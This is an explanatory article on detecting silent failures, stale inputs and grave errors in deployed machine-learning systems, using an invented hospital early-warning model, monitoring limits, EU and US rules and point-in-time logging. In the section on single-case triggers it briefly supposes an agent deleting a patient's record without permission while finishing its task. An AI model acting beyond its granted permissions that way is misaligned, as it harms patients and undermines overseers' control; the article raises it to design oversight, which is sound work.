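# Detecting serious errors and stale predictions in deployed machine-learning systems

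## How a deployed model fails without an error message

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples. It takes a description of a new case and computes a score, a category, a forecast or a piece of text. Banks use these models to stop fraudulent payments, hospitals use them to identify patients who are getting worse, and programmers use them to write code. A production system is a model in real use, together with the data pipelines that supply its inputs, the software around it and the people who act on its output. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) that the model is commonly only a small part of this system.

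Engineers monitor ordinary software by watching whether it responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error. All of these checks can pass while a model's predictions are bad, which is usually called a silent failure. Suppose a server receives yesterday's blood pressure in the field meant for today's. It computes a risk score in the usual few milliseconds, the score lies between 0 and 1 as it should, and no code fails.

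In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, Zinkevich argues that machine-learning systems are more prone to silent failures than other software. When one data source stops updating, the results stay reasonable and get worse only gradually. The app store Google Play once relied on a table that had not been updated for six months, and refreshing the table, with no other change, raised the install rate by 2%.

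Language models can also fail without an error message. In March 2026 Anthropic changed its programming assistant, Claude Code, so that a session left idle for an hour would drop its old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the session dropped it again at every later turn. The assistant kept producing answers, but users found it forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the company needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic's earlier *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and early September 2025.

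### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses an early-warning model to score 200 admissions a day. On average, 8 of these patients deteriorate, meaning they die on the ward or move to intensive care. The model flags 20 patients a day for a closer look. It catches 80% of those who deteriorate, so on average it catches 6.4 a day and misses 1.6.

| Patients per day, on average | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Total |
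| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 6.4 | 13.6 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1.6 | 178.4 | 180 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The hospital confirms each outcome 14 days after the prediction. By the time it confirms the first day's outcomes, the model has scored 2,800 admissions and missed about 22 patients.

The invented model flags 10% of stays and catches 80% of deteriorations, which is slightly better than real tools achieve. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six early-warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, where 4.6% of patients deteriorated. The best, a machine-learning model named eCART, flagged 12.9% of stays at its stricter threshold and caught 76.1% of the deteriorations.

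### Stale predictions and unacceptable errors

A stale prediction reflects an earlier state of the world than the one in which people use it. An unacceptable error harms someone so gravely that good average accuracy does not excuse it. Either failure can occur without the other.

Many stale predictions do no harm. If a patient is stable overnight, yesterday evening's score is as good this morning as a new one. Zinkevich reports that some of the models that ranked posts for Google Plus, Google's former social network, did not use the identity of individual posts, and Google could release new versions of them infrequently. Fresher data can even make a measured result worse. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues simulated faults in a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. In the twelfth week,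 repairing an increasingly stale table of listening activity lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged users who leave) with recall (the share of leavers whom the model flags). Precision rose, but recall fell by enough to outweigh the gain. A team that cared mainly about precision would still have wanted the repair.

A prediction can be disastrously wrong even when its data is current. The invented hospital's model misses an average of 1.6 patients a day while receiving fresh inputs and performing at its expected accuracy. One of these patients may be bleeding internally while every vital sign is still normal. A nurse may notice another within the hour, before the miss does much harm. The daily average counts both misses equally. A language model can also make a dangerous error, such as stating ten times the right dose, when it has been given the correct,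 up-to-date drug leaflet.

Sometimes the two failures coincide. For example, a feed of vital signs might stop at 9 a.m., the patient's blood pressure might collapse at noon, and at 2 p.m. the model might compute a low risk from the 9 a.m. reading. Edelson and colleagues found that, at the stricter threshold, eCART first flagged patients a median of 11 hours before they deteriorated, so if the feed ran a day late, the flag would typically come after the deterioration.

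### Labels and measures of accuracy

Checking whether a prediction was right requires its label, the true outcome. In the hospital, the label is whether the patient deteriorated. The label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label, and it varies widely between uses. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a disputed charge, as Leest and colleagues note, and a loan default shows up months after the lending decision. Among the clinical systems that *Validation is not enough* describes, a deterioration model typically gets its labels after 24 to 72 hours and a sepsis model after 3 to 14 days (sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection). The invented hospital's 14-day delay is at the slow end. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. Some methods estimate accuracy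 before the labels arrive, but each relies on assumptions about what has changed.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients who deteriorate that the model flags, here 6.4 of 8, or 80%. A false positive is a flagged patient who does not deteriorate, and the hospital has 13.6 of them a day. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do deteriorate, here 6.4 of 20, or 32%. Specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate that the model does not flag, here 178.4 of 192, or 93%.

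Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. The hospital's model is right for 92.4% of patients, but a model that never flagged anybody would be right for 96% and would miss all 8 patients who had the outcome. Specificity can mislead too. The sepsis model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* had a specificity of 87.6%, but only 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis, and staff got six false alerts for every true one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* recommends monitoring sensitivity and positive predictive value, presumably because clinicians notice both on the ward.

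Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With eCART's looser threshold, Edelson and colleagues counted 1,278 more deteriorations caught and 27,079 more stays flagged, or about 21 extra flags for each extra catch. Both sides of that trade carry harm. Missed cases can give staff a false sense of security. Too many false positives lead staff to ignore the tool, or draw nurses and intensive-care beds away from patients who need them more. (A false positive concerns a patient. A false alarm, by contrast, concerns the model: a monitor raises one when performance has not fallen below the agreed limit.)

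Calibration is the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the hospital's model gives an average risk of 4% and 8 of 200 patients deteriorate, it is calibrated overall. If 12 of 200 deteriorate during a hard winter while the average predicted risk stays at 4%, the model may still rank patients correctly, but its risks are a third too low on average, and patients who should cross a fixed threshold stay under it. *Validation is not enough* lists this pattern, failed calibration behind intact ranking, among three recurrent failures of clinical models after release. A team that tracks only ranking, commonly measured by the AUROC, will miss it. The AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

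### Four causes, and why the inputs alone do not separate them

A population change is a change in the mix of cases that reach the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis model as the pandemic arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period as hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been right about many of them, but nurses still had 43% more alerts to handle each day.

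Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose the invented hospital begins to treat low oxygen readings earlier and more aggressively on the wards. The inputs at admission stay the same, but fewer patients with low readings end up in intensive care, so the model's risk estimates for them become too high.

A pipeline fault is an error in collecting or computing a model's inputs that makes the recorded data differ from reality. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model used at the University of Michigan's hospital to predict infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. A problem in the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some of the data for several weeks, and the model did not run on 10 of 356 days. When the team later rescored the same patients from complete records, the risk score differed by more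 than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 46 of 26,864 hospital stays. Of those 46 stays, 41 included many days on which the pipeline had failed.

Finally, a model ages as many small population changes and drifts add up and nobody refits it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and then scored patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged 7 more of the 89 without it, a mild decline for most of a decade. Other systems age much faster. Zinkevich reports that most advertising systems must be updated daily, and that an outdated search model for Google Play can do harm in under a month.

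Different causes can produce the same change in the recorded inputs, which makes them hard for a monitoring team to tell apart. Leest and colleagues show this with the streaming service. In one scenario, users listen less, so their recorded activity falls, and more of them cancel. In the other, the software fails to match some users to their listening history and fills in zeros. Their recorded activity also falls, but they are listening as much as ever and are no more likely to cancel. The first scenario may call for retraining the model, and the second for repairing the match. If the team retrained on the false zeros, the model would learn that subscribers with no recorded activity often stay. The fault also looks like concept drift in the recorded data, because users with zero recorded activity now behave differently from before.

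A known change in medical practice may or may not matter to a model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks blood for signs of heart damage, and the monitoring pipeline found no shift. At another hospital, it did find a shift when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests.

With hindsight a team can split off the effect of the pipeline. Ötles and colleagues had the model's AUROC for 2019–20 from the hospital's research database (0.778) and for 2020–21 from the live feed (0.767). They then extracted the second year again from the research database, where records have had time to settle, and got 0.783. The total gap is the sum of a difference over time and a difference between pipelines:

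0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

Ranking improved slightly with the change of year, then worsened by more than that with the change of pipeline to the live feed. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (lower is better), worsened mostly with the change of year, from 0.163 to 0.186, and rose only to 0.189 with the change of pipeline. The gap in ranking is small enough to be chance (95% interval −0.033 to 0.056), so the method is more useful here than the particular result. However, it counts population change, concept drift and ageing together as "time", and it needs labels and settled records, which a team does not have on the day the model makes its predictions.

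### The order of the work, and who does it

In hospitals it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring a deployed model. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that monitoring methods were mostly ad hoc. One clinical informaticist recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, and that the first rule was to check a model once a year. Monitoring needs at least four kinds of people. Data scientists know the model, engineers know the pipelines, and domain experts (doctors and nurses) know what a mistake means. The owner of the decision, perhaps the hospital's medical director, is accountable for what staff do with the scores and can switch the model off. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported too many sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020, and the hospital paused the alerts within about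 a month of its first COVID-19 admission.

The order of the work follows from what each step needs:

1. The owner of the decision and the domain experts decide which errors and delays are unacceptable. Without that, nobody can say how large a drop in sensitivity deserves an alarm.
2. Engineers record what the system knew at each prediction. They have to start early, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing record months later. Each input also needs a named owner, as Zinkevich advises.
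3. Data scientists look for stale predictions and estimate accuracy while the labels are still on their way. Clinicians help by announcing changes in treatment or testing beforehand.
4. Domain experts examine individual decisions for rare, grave errors that the averages hide.
5. All four groups agree on the alarms, on who answers each one, and on what that person may do without asking.
6. Data scientists and engineers replay past cases through the model and its monitors to find failures that live monitoring missed or met too late. The owner of the decision then goes back to the first step with what they found.

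## Deciding which errors and delays are unacceptable

Before anyone can monitor a model, somebody has to define "serious" and "too old" as limits that a person or a program can check. In the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, tools largely automate monitoring and reporting, but people still do much of the configuration. The right limits depend on what the system is for and where it runs, so data scientists cannot find them in the data alone.

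### Decisions and consequences

The team starts by listing the decisions that use the model's output, because the harm from a wrong score depends on the decision. In the invented hospital, staff use the score to choose which 20 patients to check more closely. If a patient who is getting worse receives a low score, she still gets the ordinary ward care she would have had without the model. But if nurses also begin to skip night-time readings for patients with low scores, the same wrong score leaves her with less than ordinary care, even though the model hasn't changed.

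Uses spread like this, so the list needs regular updating. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly advises banks to watch for conditions that could make a minor model important. It bases a model's importance on its purpose and on how much the business relies on its output. But it defines model risk by its financial consequences, which is too narrow for a hospital.

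For each decision, the domain experts then rank the possible errors by how bad the harm is and whether anybody would notice in time to prevent it. The hospital's ranking might look like this, with the gravest error first:

| Error | Likely harm | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model scores a patient on somebody else's data | Wrong decisions about one or more patients, with no visible sign of a mistake | Every case triggers a review |
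| A patient whom the model never flagged dies unexpectedly on the ward | A death that staff might have prevented | Every case triggers a review |
| The model misses a deterioration of any kind | Later treatment, sometimes with a worse outcome | Sensitivity of at least 70% |
| A nurse makes a needless check | Lost time and, eventually, less trust in the flags | At most 20 a day on average |

### What a mistake costs

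The ranking puts a missed deterioration above a needless check, but it does not settle how many needless checks are worth making to avoid one miss. For that the team needs a ratio. Let the hospital's clinicians settle on 50, so that one missed deterioration costs as much as 50 needless checks. With one needless check as the unit:

daily cost = 50 × missed deteriorations + 1 × needless checks

The current model's loss is 50 × 1.6 + 13.6 = 93.6 units a day. The table compares it with a candidate model that the hospital is considering for release and two policies that need no model.

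| | Missed per day | Needless checks per day | Accuracy | Daily cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 1.6 | 13.6 | 92.4% | 93.6 |
| Candidate model | 4.0 | 11.2 | 92.4% | 211.2 |
| Flag nobody | 8.0 | 0 | 96.0% | 400.0 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 192 | 4.0% | 192.0 |

Both models make 15.2 mistakes a day, but the candidate costs more than twice as much because 2.4 of its mistakes are missed patients where the current model makes needless checks instead. On these figures, the candidate also costs more than flagging everybody. Flagging nobody is the most accurate of the four policies and the most expensive.

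The figure of 50 is a judgement that clinicians will disagree about, so it is useful to check whether other values would change the choice of model. If the ratio is r, the weighted total of errors is 1.6r + 13.6 for the current model and 4r + 11.2 for the candidate. The current model has the lower total whenever r is above 1, and flagging everybody beats it only when r is above about 112. Clinicians who argue for 20 would therefore choose the current model, as would those who argue for 100.

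The ratio matters more for the threshold. For a patient with risk p, the expected harm is 50p without a flag and 1 − p with one. The two are equal when p is 1/51, or about 2%. If the model's risks are calibrated, the hospital should flag everybody above 2%. That threshold is half the average patient's risk, so it would probably produce far more than 20 flags a day.

That advice exposes two weak assumptions in the cost table. The formula gives the hundredth needless check of the day the same weight as the first, although by then the nurses have no time left for other work. It also assumes that flagging a patient prevents all the harm that a miss would cause. The table is safer to use for comparing models that flag similar numbers of patients.

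In practice, the choice of alert threshold can depend on how many needless flags a hospital would accept to catch one more case. eCART's looser threshold added about 20 needless flags for each extra catch, so it suits a hospital that would accept 50 but not one that would accept only 15.

### Rate limits and single-case triggers

A rate limit, which caps how often an error may happen, suits errors that every working model makes. For example, the hospital's model misses about 11 deteriorations a week, and a committee would learn little from reviewing each one.

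A single-case trigger starts a review after one error. It is useful when the harm is too grave to wait for a second case, or when one case can reveal a fault. For example, if the model scores a patient on somebody else's blood tests, the system has matched records incorrectly, and it has probably done so for other patients too. The hospital therefore ranks this error first, and it calls for a review even when the patient comes to no harm.

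The trigger has to be narrow enough that people can review every case it flags. If one miss in 20 ends in an unexpected death, the hospital will hold about 29 reviews a year, which seems manageable. A rate limit is hardly practical for the rarest errors, because the team would need a very large number of cases to estimate the rate.

The same division works for language models. Recommending a dose ten times too high should trigger a review at once, while long-winded answers call for a limit on how often they occur. Agents, which are language models that operate other software to carry out tasks, need triggers on their actions as well as their results. Naveed and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. If an agent deletes a patient's record without permission, somebody should review the case even if the agent finished its task.

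### Absolute and relative limits

The 70% floor on sensitivity is an absolute limit, meaning that it does not depend on the model's past performance. Such a limit is easiest to defend when it is based on how well the alternative to the model would perform. For example, if the hospital's old paper-based score would catch 70% of deteriorations with the same number of needless checks, patients would be better off with that score once the model's sensitivity fell below 70%.

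A relative limit compares the model with a reference period, an earlier stretch of data with known labels and acceptable performance. The hospital might require sensitivity to stay within 5 percentage points of the reference period's 80%. A fall to 74% would break this limit while staying above the floor, so the team would learn of the change earlier. A relative limit is also useful when nobody can justify an absolute number.

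A limit on how far performance may fall from a reference period offers no protection if the model was bad to begin with. If the team renews the reference period every year, sensitivity can also fall by 4 points a year, from 80% to 60% in five years, without breaking the limit. Keeping the original reference period applies the limit to the total decline.

Both kinds of limit can mislead when the measure itself depends on the mix of patients. If a mild summer halves the number of deteriorations to 4 a day, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model catches 3.2 patients and needlessly flags about 13.9. Its positive predictive value drops from 32% to 19% although it is no worse at its job. Sensitivity is a better basis for a limit here. The hospital could reasonably use both limits on it, with 75% as a warning and 70% as the point at which staff go back to paper. (How to tell a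 real fall from chance is a question for the design of alarms.)

### Failure in one slice

A model can stay within a limit on average performance while failing in one slice, a subgroup that the team examines separately. Suppose the hospital has 8 deteriorations a day, of which the cancer ward has one every two days. A new charting form then breaks one of the model's inputs on that ward, and sensitivity there falls from 80% to 20%. Over 30 days, the model misses 12 of the ward's 15 deteriorations, up from 3. Across the whole hospital, it still catches 6.1 patients a day, down from 6.4, so overall sensitivity is 76%, within both limits. Naveed and colleagues describe the same problem in a commercial recommendation model, whose measured accuracy stays stable while outcomes for a protected group get worse.

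It is probably better to set separate limits for a handful of slices chosen in advance than for every slice. An estimate from 15 cases a month is noisy, and in a hospital with 30 wards a few would break their limits by chance. Good slices to choose are groups for whom an error does more harm, wards whose data arrives through a separate pipeline, and groups that anti-discrimination law protects.

### Maximum age

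An input's maximum acceptable age depends on how fast the thing it describes changes and how soon staff need to act on it. A blood pressure reading can be out of date within an hour, but a date of birth doesn't change. The team should count age from when the measurement was taken, because a new score can be based on readings that are hours old.

Ages also add up. If the hospital accepts vital signs up to 4 hours old and leaves each score on the screen for another 4, a nurse may act on readings taken 8 hours ago. It makes more sense to start from the bedside and work backwards. If the invented model gives as much warning as eCART, a median of 11 hours, a 6-hour delay cuts that to 5 hours and leaves no warning at all for patients who would have had less than 6. Clinicians who accept that could divide the 6 hours like this:

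| Item | Maximum age | What happens after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vital signs | 4 hours when the model computes the score | A nurse takes new readings |
| Blood tests | 24 hours when the model computes the score | The model treats them as missing |
| Score | 2 hours on the screen | The screen shows "no current score" |
| Model | 12 months since its last full review | The owner of the decision renews or withdraws it |

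An event can make a prediction or document out of date, however recent it is. Surgery can make a patient's score from an hour earlier worthless. A language model that answers questions about a drug should stop using the old leaflet as soon as the manufacturer issues a new one. When several models share a data feed, the use that needs the freshest data should set the maximum age.

### Legal duties in the European Union

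The EU's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The duties on monitoring and incidents apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain uses listed in Annex III and certain products under Annex I, which includes medical devices. The invented hospital is a deployer, and if it built the model itself, it is probably a provider too.

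*Article 26*, as the European Commission published it in May 2026, requires deployers to monitor a system in line with its instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is long enough for a 14-day label delay but too short for a team that wants to replay last winter's cases in the autumn.

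Providers have a wider duty under *Article 72*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires them to report even a single serious incident. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement. Latham & Watkins explain in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that the 2-day limit also applies to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before any investigation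 that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause, which could include retraining the model.

These deadlines run from the day somebody becomes aware of the incident. A hospital that takes 60 days to discover an error can still report it on time, so it needs its own limit on how long an error may go unnoticed.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and medical-device law covers other incidents. If the hospital's model counts as a device, an ordinary missed deterioration would not fall under Article 73, but systematic failures affecting one ethnic group might.

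According to Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, draft guidance that the Commission released for consultation in September 2025 counts a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. The provider's reporting duties would then pass to the deployer, so a hospital that buys its model should know how to file a report itself.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, postponed the start of Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so they kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for the group of products that includes medical devices.

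It is less clear whom Articles 72 and 73 bind today. Most of the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. The amended Article 111 also appears to exempt systems that reach the market before that part applies, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

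### Guidance for banks in the United States

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance recommends "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with what happened. If a bank finds a material error, or a persistent deviation beyond its performance thresholds, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The bank chooses those thresholds. The guidance also recommends that experts challenge the model throughout its life, and that they have enough independence and standing to force a change, which is a good reason not to let developers set the thresholds alone.

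SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor model-risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank using a language model to answer customers has to set limits on errors and delays under its own risk-management rules.

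## Recording what the system knew at each prediction

To check its limits on age and sensitivity, the invented hospital needs to know what the model computed, when, and from which data. A point-in-time record holds exactly the information the system had when it made a prediction. The team needs these records for monitoring, to match each score with an outcome that arrives two weeks later. It also needs them for historical replay, running a model or monitor over past cases as if they were arriving now.

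### Four times for every input

One timestamp per measurement is not enough. A blood test has four times that matter:

- Event time: a nurse takes the sample.
- Recording time: the laboratory enters the result.
- Availability time: the result reaches the table from which the model reads.
- Time of use: a nurse acts on the score.

The model computes the score between the last two. The gap between event and use is the age of the data at the bedside, which the hospital has limited to 6 hours for vital signs. The gap between recording and availability is the delay in the pipeline, which engineers may be able to shorten.

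These gaps can last hours or days. At the University of Michigan, Ötles and colleagues built a live feed with a delay of up to 8 hours, because nurses may take a whole shift to enter non-urgent readings. The research database received data between a day and a week after staff entered it.

### A log entry for one score

At 10:00 on a Tuesday the hospital's model scores a patient, using these inputs among others (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen):

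| Input | Value | Happened | Recorded | Available | Prediction used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systolic blood pressure | 104 mmHg | Tue 08:50 | Tue 09:10 | Tue 09:12 | Tue 10:40 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | Tue 06:30 | Tue 09:40 | Tue 09:42 | Tue 10:40 |
| Lactate | 1.6 mmol/L | Mon 14:00 | Mon 15:30 | Mon 15:35 | Tue 10:40 |

The rest of the entry describes the prediction:

| Field | Entry |
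| --- | --- |
| Patient | Pseudonym 48213, ward 7 |
| Score computed | Tue 10:00 |
| Versions | Model 3.2, code revision a41f |
| Score and threshold | 6%, with a flag from 10% |
| Action | No flag, ordinary care |
| Outcome, added later | Intensive care on Tue at 15:30, confirmed 14 days later |

The log should include the threshold because the hospital can change it without changing the model. It should also include the action taken after a flag, because treatment may prevent the deterioration and make the flag look like a mistake. Finally, it should record which inputs were missing and when the model failed to run. Otherwise, nobody can later distinguish a patient who had no score from one whose log entry was lost.

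Real systems keep similar records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Stanford's hospital that stores identifiers, times, inputs and the score, and a scheduled program that adds the outcome once it is known. For *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022) logged the date, inputs and risk score of each request in three German hospitals. They could then run one hospital's logged requests through another hospital's model without installing that model at the first hospital.

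A log is also evidence, so it helps if nobody can edit it without being detected. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that looks for money laundering in simulated bank payments. Each entry in the system's log depends mathematically on the one before it, so an automatic check can find the first altered entry.

### Three hours of foresight

Suppose a nurse took a new blood sample from the same patient at 08:00 that Tuesday. The laboratory entered the result, a lactate of 4.1, at 11:00, and the model could read it from 11:05. The 10:00 score therefore used Monday's value of 1.6 and was 6%. The 12:00 score used the new value and was 19%, which raised a flag three and a half hours before the patient went to intensive care.

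Months later, a data scientist replays that day from a table that stores each result under its sampling time. For the 10:00 score, she looks up the latest lactate sampled before 10:00 and gets 4.1. The replayed score is 17%, so the model seems to have raised the flag two hours earlier than it did. Every replayed score between 08:00 and 11:00 can use a result up to three hours before anyone had it. This is a form of leakage, the use of information that was not available at the time of the prediction.

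Leakage can also make a replay catch a deterioration that the live model missed. If the patient had gone to intensive care at 11:30, the live model would have missed her and the replayed model would have caught her. If that happened every other day, the replay would catch 6.9 of 8 deteriorations a day, or 86%, compared with 80% for the live model. If a team used the replay as its reference period, the live model would be more than 5 percentage points below it and would break its relative limit on the first day, even though it had not got any worse.

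The usual size of this effect is unclear. Corbin and colleagues tested 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, first on the research database and then live. All 12 had a lower AUROC live, by 1 point (calcium) to 8 points (sodium). They suggest that some inputs that looked available in the database were missing live. Changes over time and imperfect matching of the two data sources could also explain the drop, and the study does not separate the three explanations. Sun and colleagues removed inputs that revealed the diagnosis and found almost no gap, with an average AUROC at discharge of 94.8% on past data and 94.2% live.

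### Overwritten records and point-in-time joins

An availability time doesn't help if the database later overwrites the value. If the laboratory corrects the lactate from 4.1 to 3.4 at 13:30 and the table keeps only the corrected figure, nobody can reproduce the 12:00 score.

Hospital records often change in this way. Ötles and colleagues report that a medication's start and end dates change with the treatment plan, and that the marker for an abnormal result can appear up to a day after the result. They found that 77% of the 8,070 inputs differed at least once between the live system and the research database, although only 20% differed in more than 1% of cases. The scores computed from the two sets of inputs had a correlation of 0.9. Replacing only the live medication histories with the later versions raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study. Some of the differences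 arise because the research database includes information recorded after the prediction, and others come from faults in the live feed, such as inconsistent codes for a patient's location.

The remedy is to add a new row for each correction and leave the old row alone. A point-in-time join then selects the inputs for a prediction computed at time *t* in three steps:

1. Keep only rows whose availability time is no later than *t*.
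2. Where several rows describe the same event, keep the one that arrived last.
3. Take the row with the latest event time.

| Score computed | Lactate from a point-in-time join | Lactate by sampling time, from an overwritten table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tue 10:00 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Tue 12:00 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Tue 14:00 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The join has to filter by arrival before it picks the latest values. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, does this for recommendations. In its example, the model sees a user's actions from times 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, while a slow network delays actions 4 and 5. If engineers later rebuild the history by event time, they get all seven actions, including the two the model had not seen. ByteDance numbers each action when it arrives and, when rebuilding a history, leaves out any action numbered higher than the last one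 the model had seen. In a two-hour test, 97–100% of rebuilt histories matched the original exactly with this filter, compared with 16–25% without it. A single late action is enough to prevent an exact match, so most of the data may have been correct even without the filter.

*Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) warns that building such joins by hand is complex and error-prone. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that these joins also do not address staleness. At 10:00, for example, the join correctly returns Monday's lactate result, however old it is.

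If a hospital cannot make its database keep old versions, it can choose inputs that change less. Ötles and colleagues replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel or alter, with records of the doses that patients received. This delays the signal, because an order comes before the dose.

Outcomes have an availability time too. If the hospital replays a retraining dated 1 March, the model may learn only from outcomes that staff had confirmed by that date, which excludes patients from the last 14 days of February. Abolfadl applies the same rule to investigators' verdicts on payments.

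### Testing the record

A team should not assume that its log is complete. It can take a few hundred logged predictions each night and run three checks:

1. Feed the logged inputs to the logged version of the model and compare the new score with the logged one. A difference suggests a missing input or the wrong version of the model or code.
2. Rebuild the inputs from the source tables with the point-in-time join and compare them with the logged inputs. A difference suggests an overwritten record or a mistake in the join.
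3. Change every record that became available after the prediction and rebuild the inputs again. If any input moves, later information is leaking in.

Abolfadl ran a version of the third check on randomly generated payments and compared the inputs that his batch and live programs computed. The tests found three defects that code review had missed. The history for an account's first payment counted one earlier payment instead of none. The live program mixed up an account's incoming and outgoing payments. It also treated payments from the same millisecond as if they had come earlier. Abolfadl writes that all three would have inflated the measured performance, though only the last is strictly about timing.

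The first check should compare decisions as well as scores. When Abolfadl converted a model to ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth. But the conversion rounded numbers differently, which pushed some scores across the alert threshold of about 0.0004. Of 303,129 decisions, 774 changed, and the number of alerts rose by 12%. The payments were simulated, so the 12% may not hold at a real bank, but rounding can cause the same problem wherever many scores lie close to the threshold.

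### What to keep

Engineers can log the inputs that the model received or rebuild them later from the source data. Logging them would take little storage at the invented hospital. A new score every 2 hours over a four-day stay makes 48 scores per admission. If the inputs for each score take 10 kilobytes, 200 admissions a day add about 96 megabytes, or 35 gigabytes a year. Corbin and colleagues paid less than $300 for computing and storage in a five-week trial of their 12 models. The hospital should still keep the source data, including old versions, because a candidate model may need an input that the current model doesn't use.

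Logging everything takes a lot of storage when each prediction depends on a long history. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta stopped copying a user's whole history into every training example. Meta stores the recent part in full, and for the rest only the start and end times, the length and an optional checksum, a short code used to check that the rebuilt history is the same. This cut the data written to the shared training set by 46.2%. The method works because a user's history only grows, but Guo and colleagues note that other inputs may be overwritten in place. ByteDance's results without the arrival filter suggest that start and end times are also a weak guard against data that arrives late.

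For training runs, *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that saves the code, data and intermediate states of each run, so that an engineer can add a log statement months later and rerun only the part that produces the logged value. This can recover anything the saved program can recompute, but not a lactate value that somebody has overwritten.

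Keeping a sample saves space but loses rare errors. A random tenth of the hospital's log would contain one missed deterioration about every six days. The hospital would do better to keep everything until the outcomes arrive, and then keep only the records of the 8 patients a day who deteriorated and a random tenth of the other 192, or about 27 patients a day in total. In later calculations, each patient from the random tenth counts ten times. The hospital would still lose most of the cases that matter later for another reason, such as a complaint after a year. The full log takes 35 gigabytes a year, so saving storage alone hardly justifies that loss.

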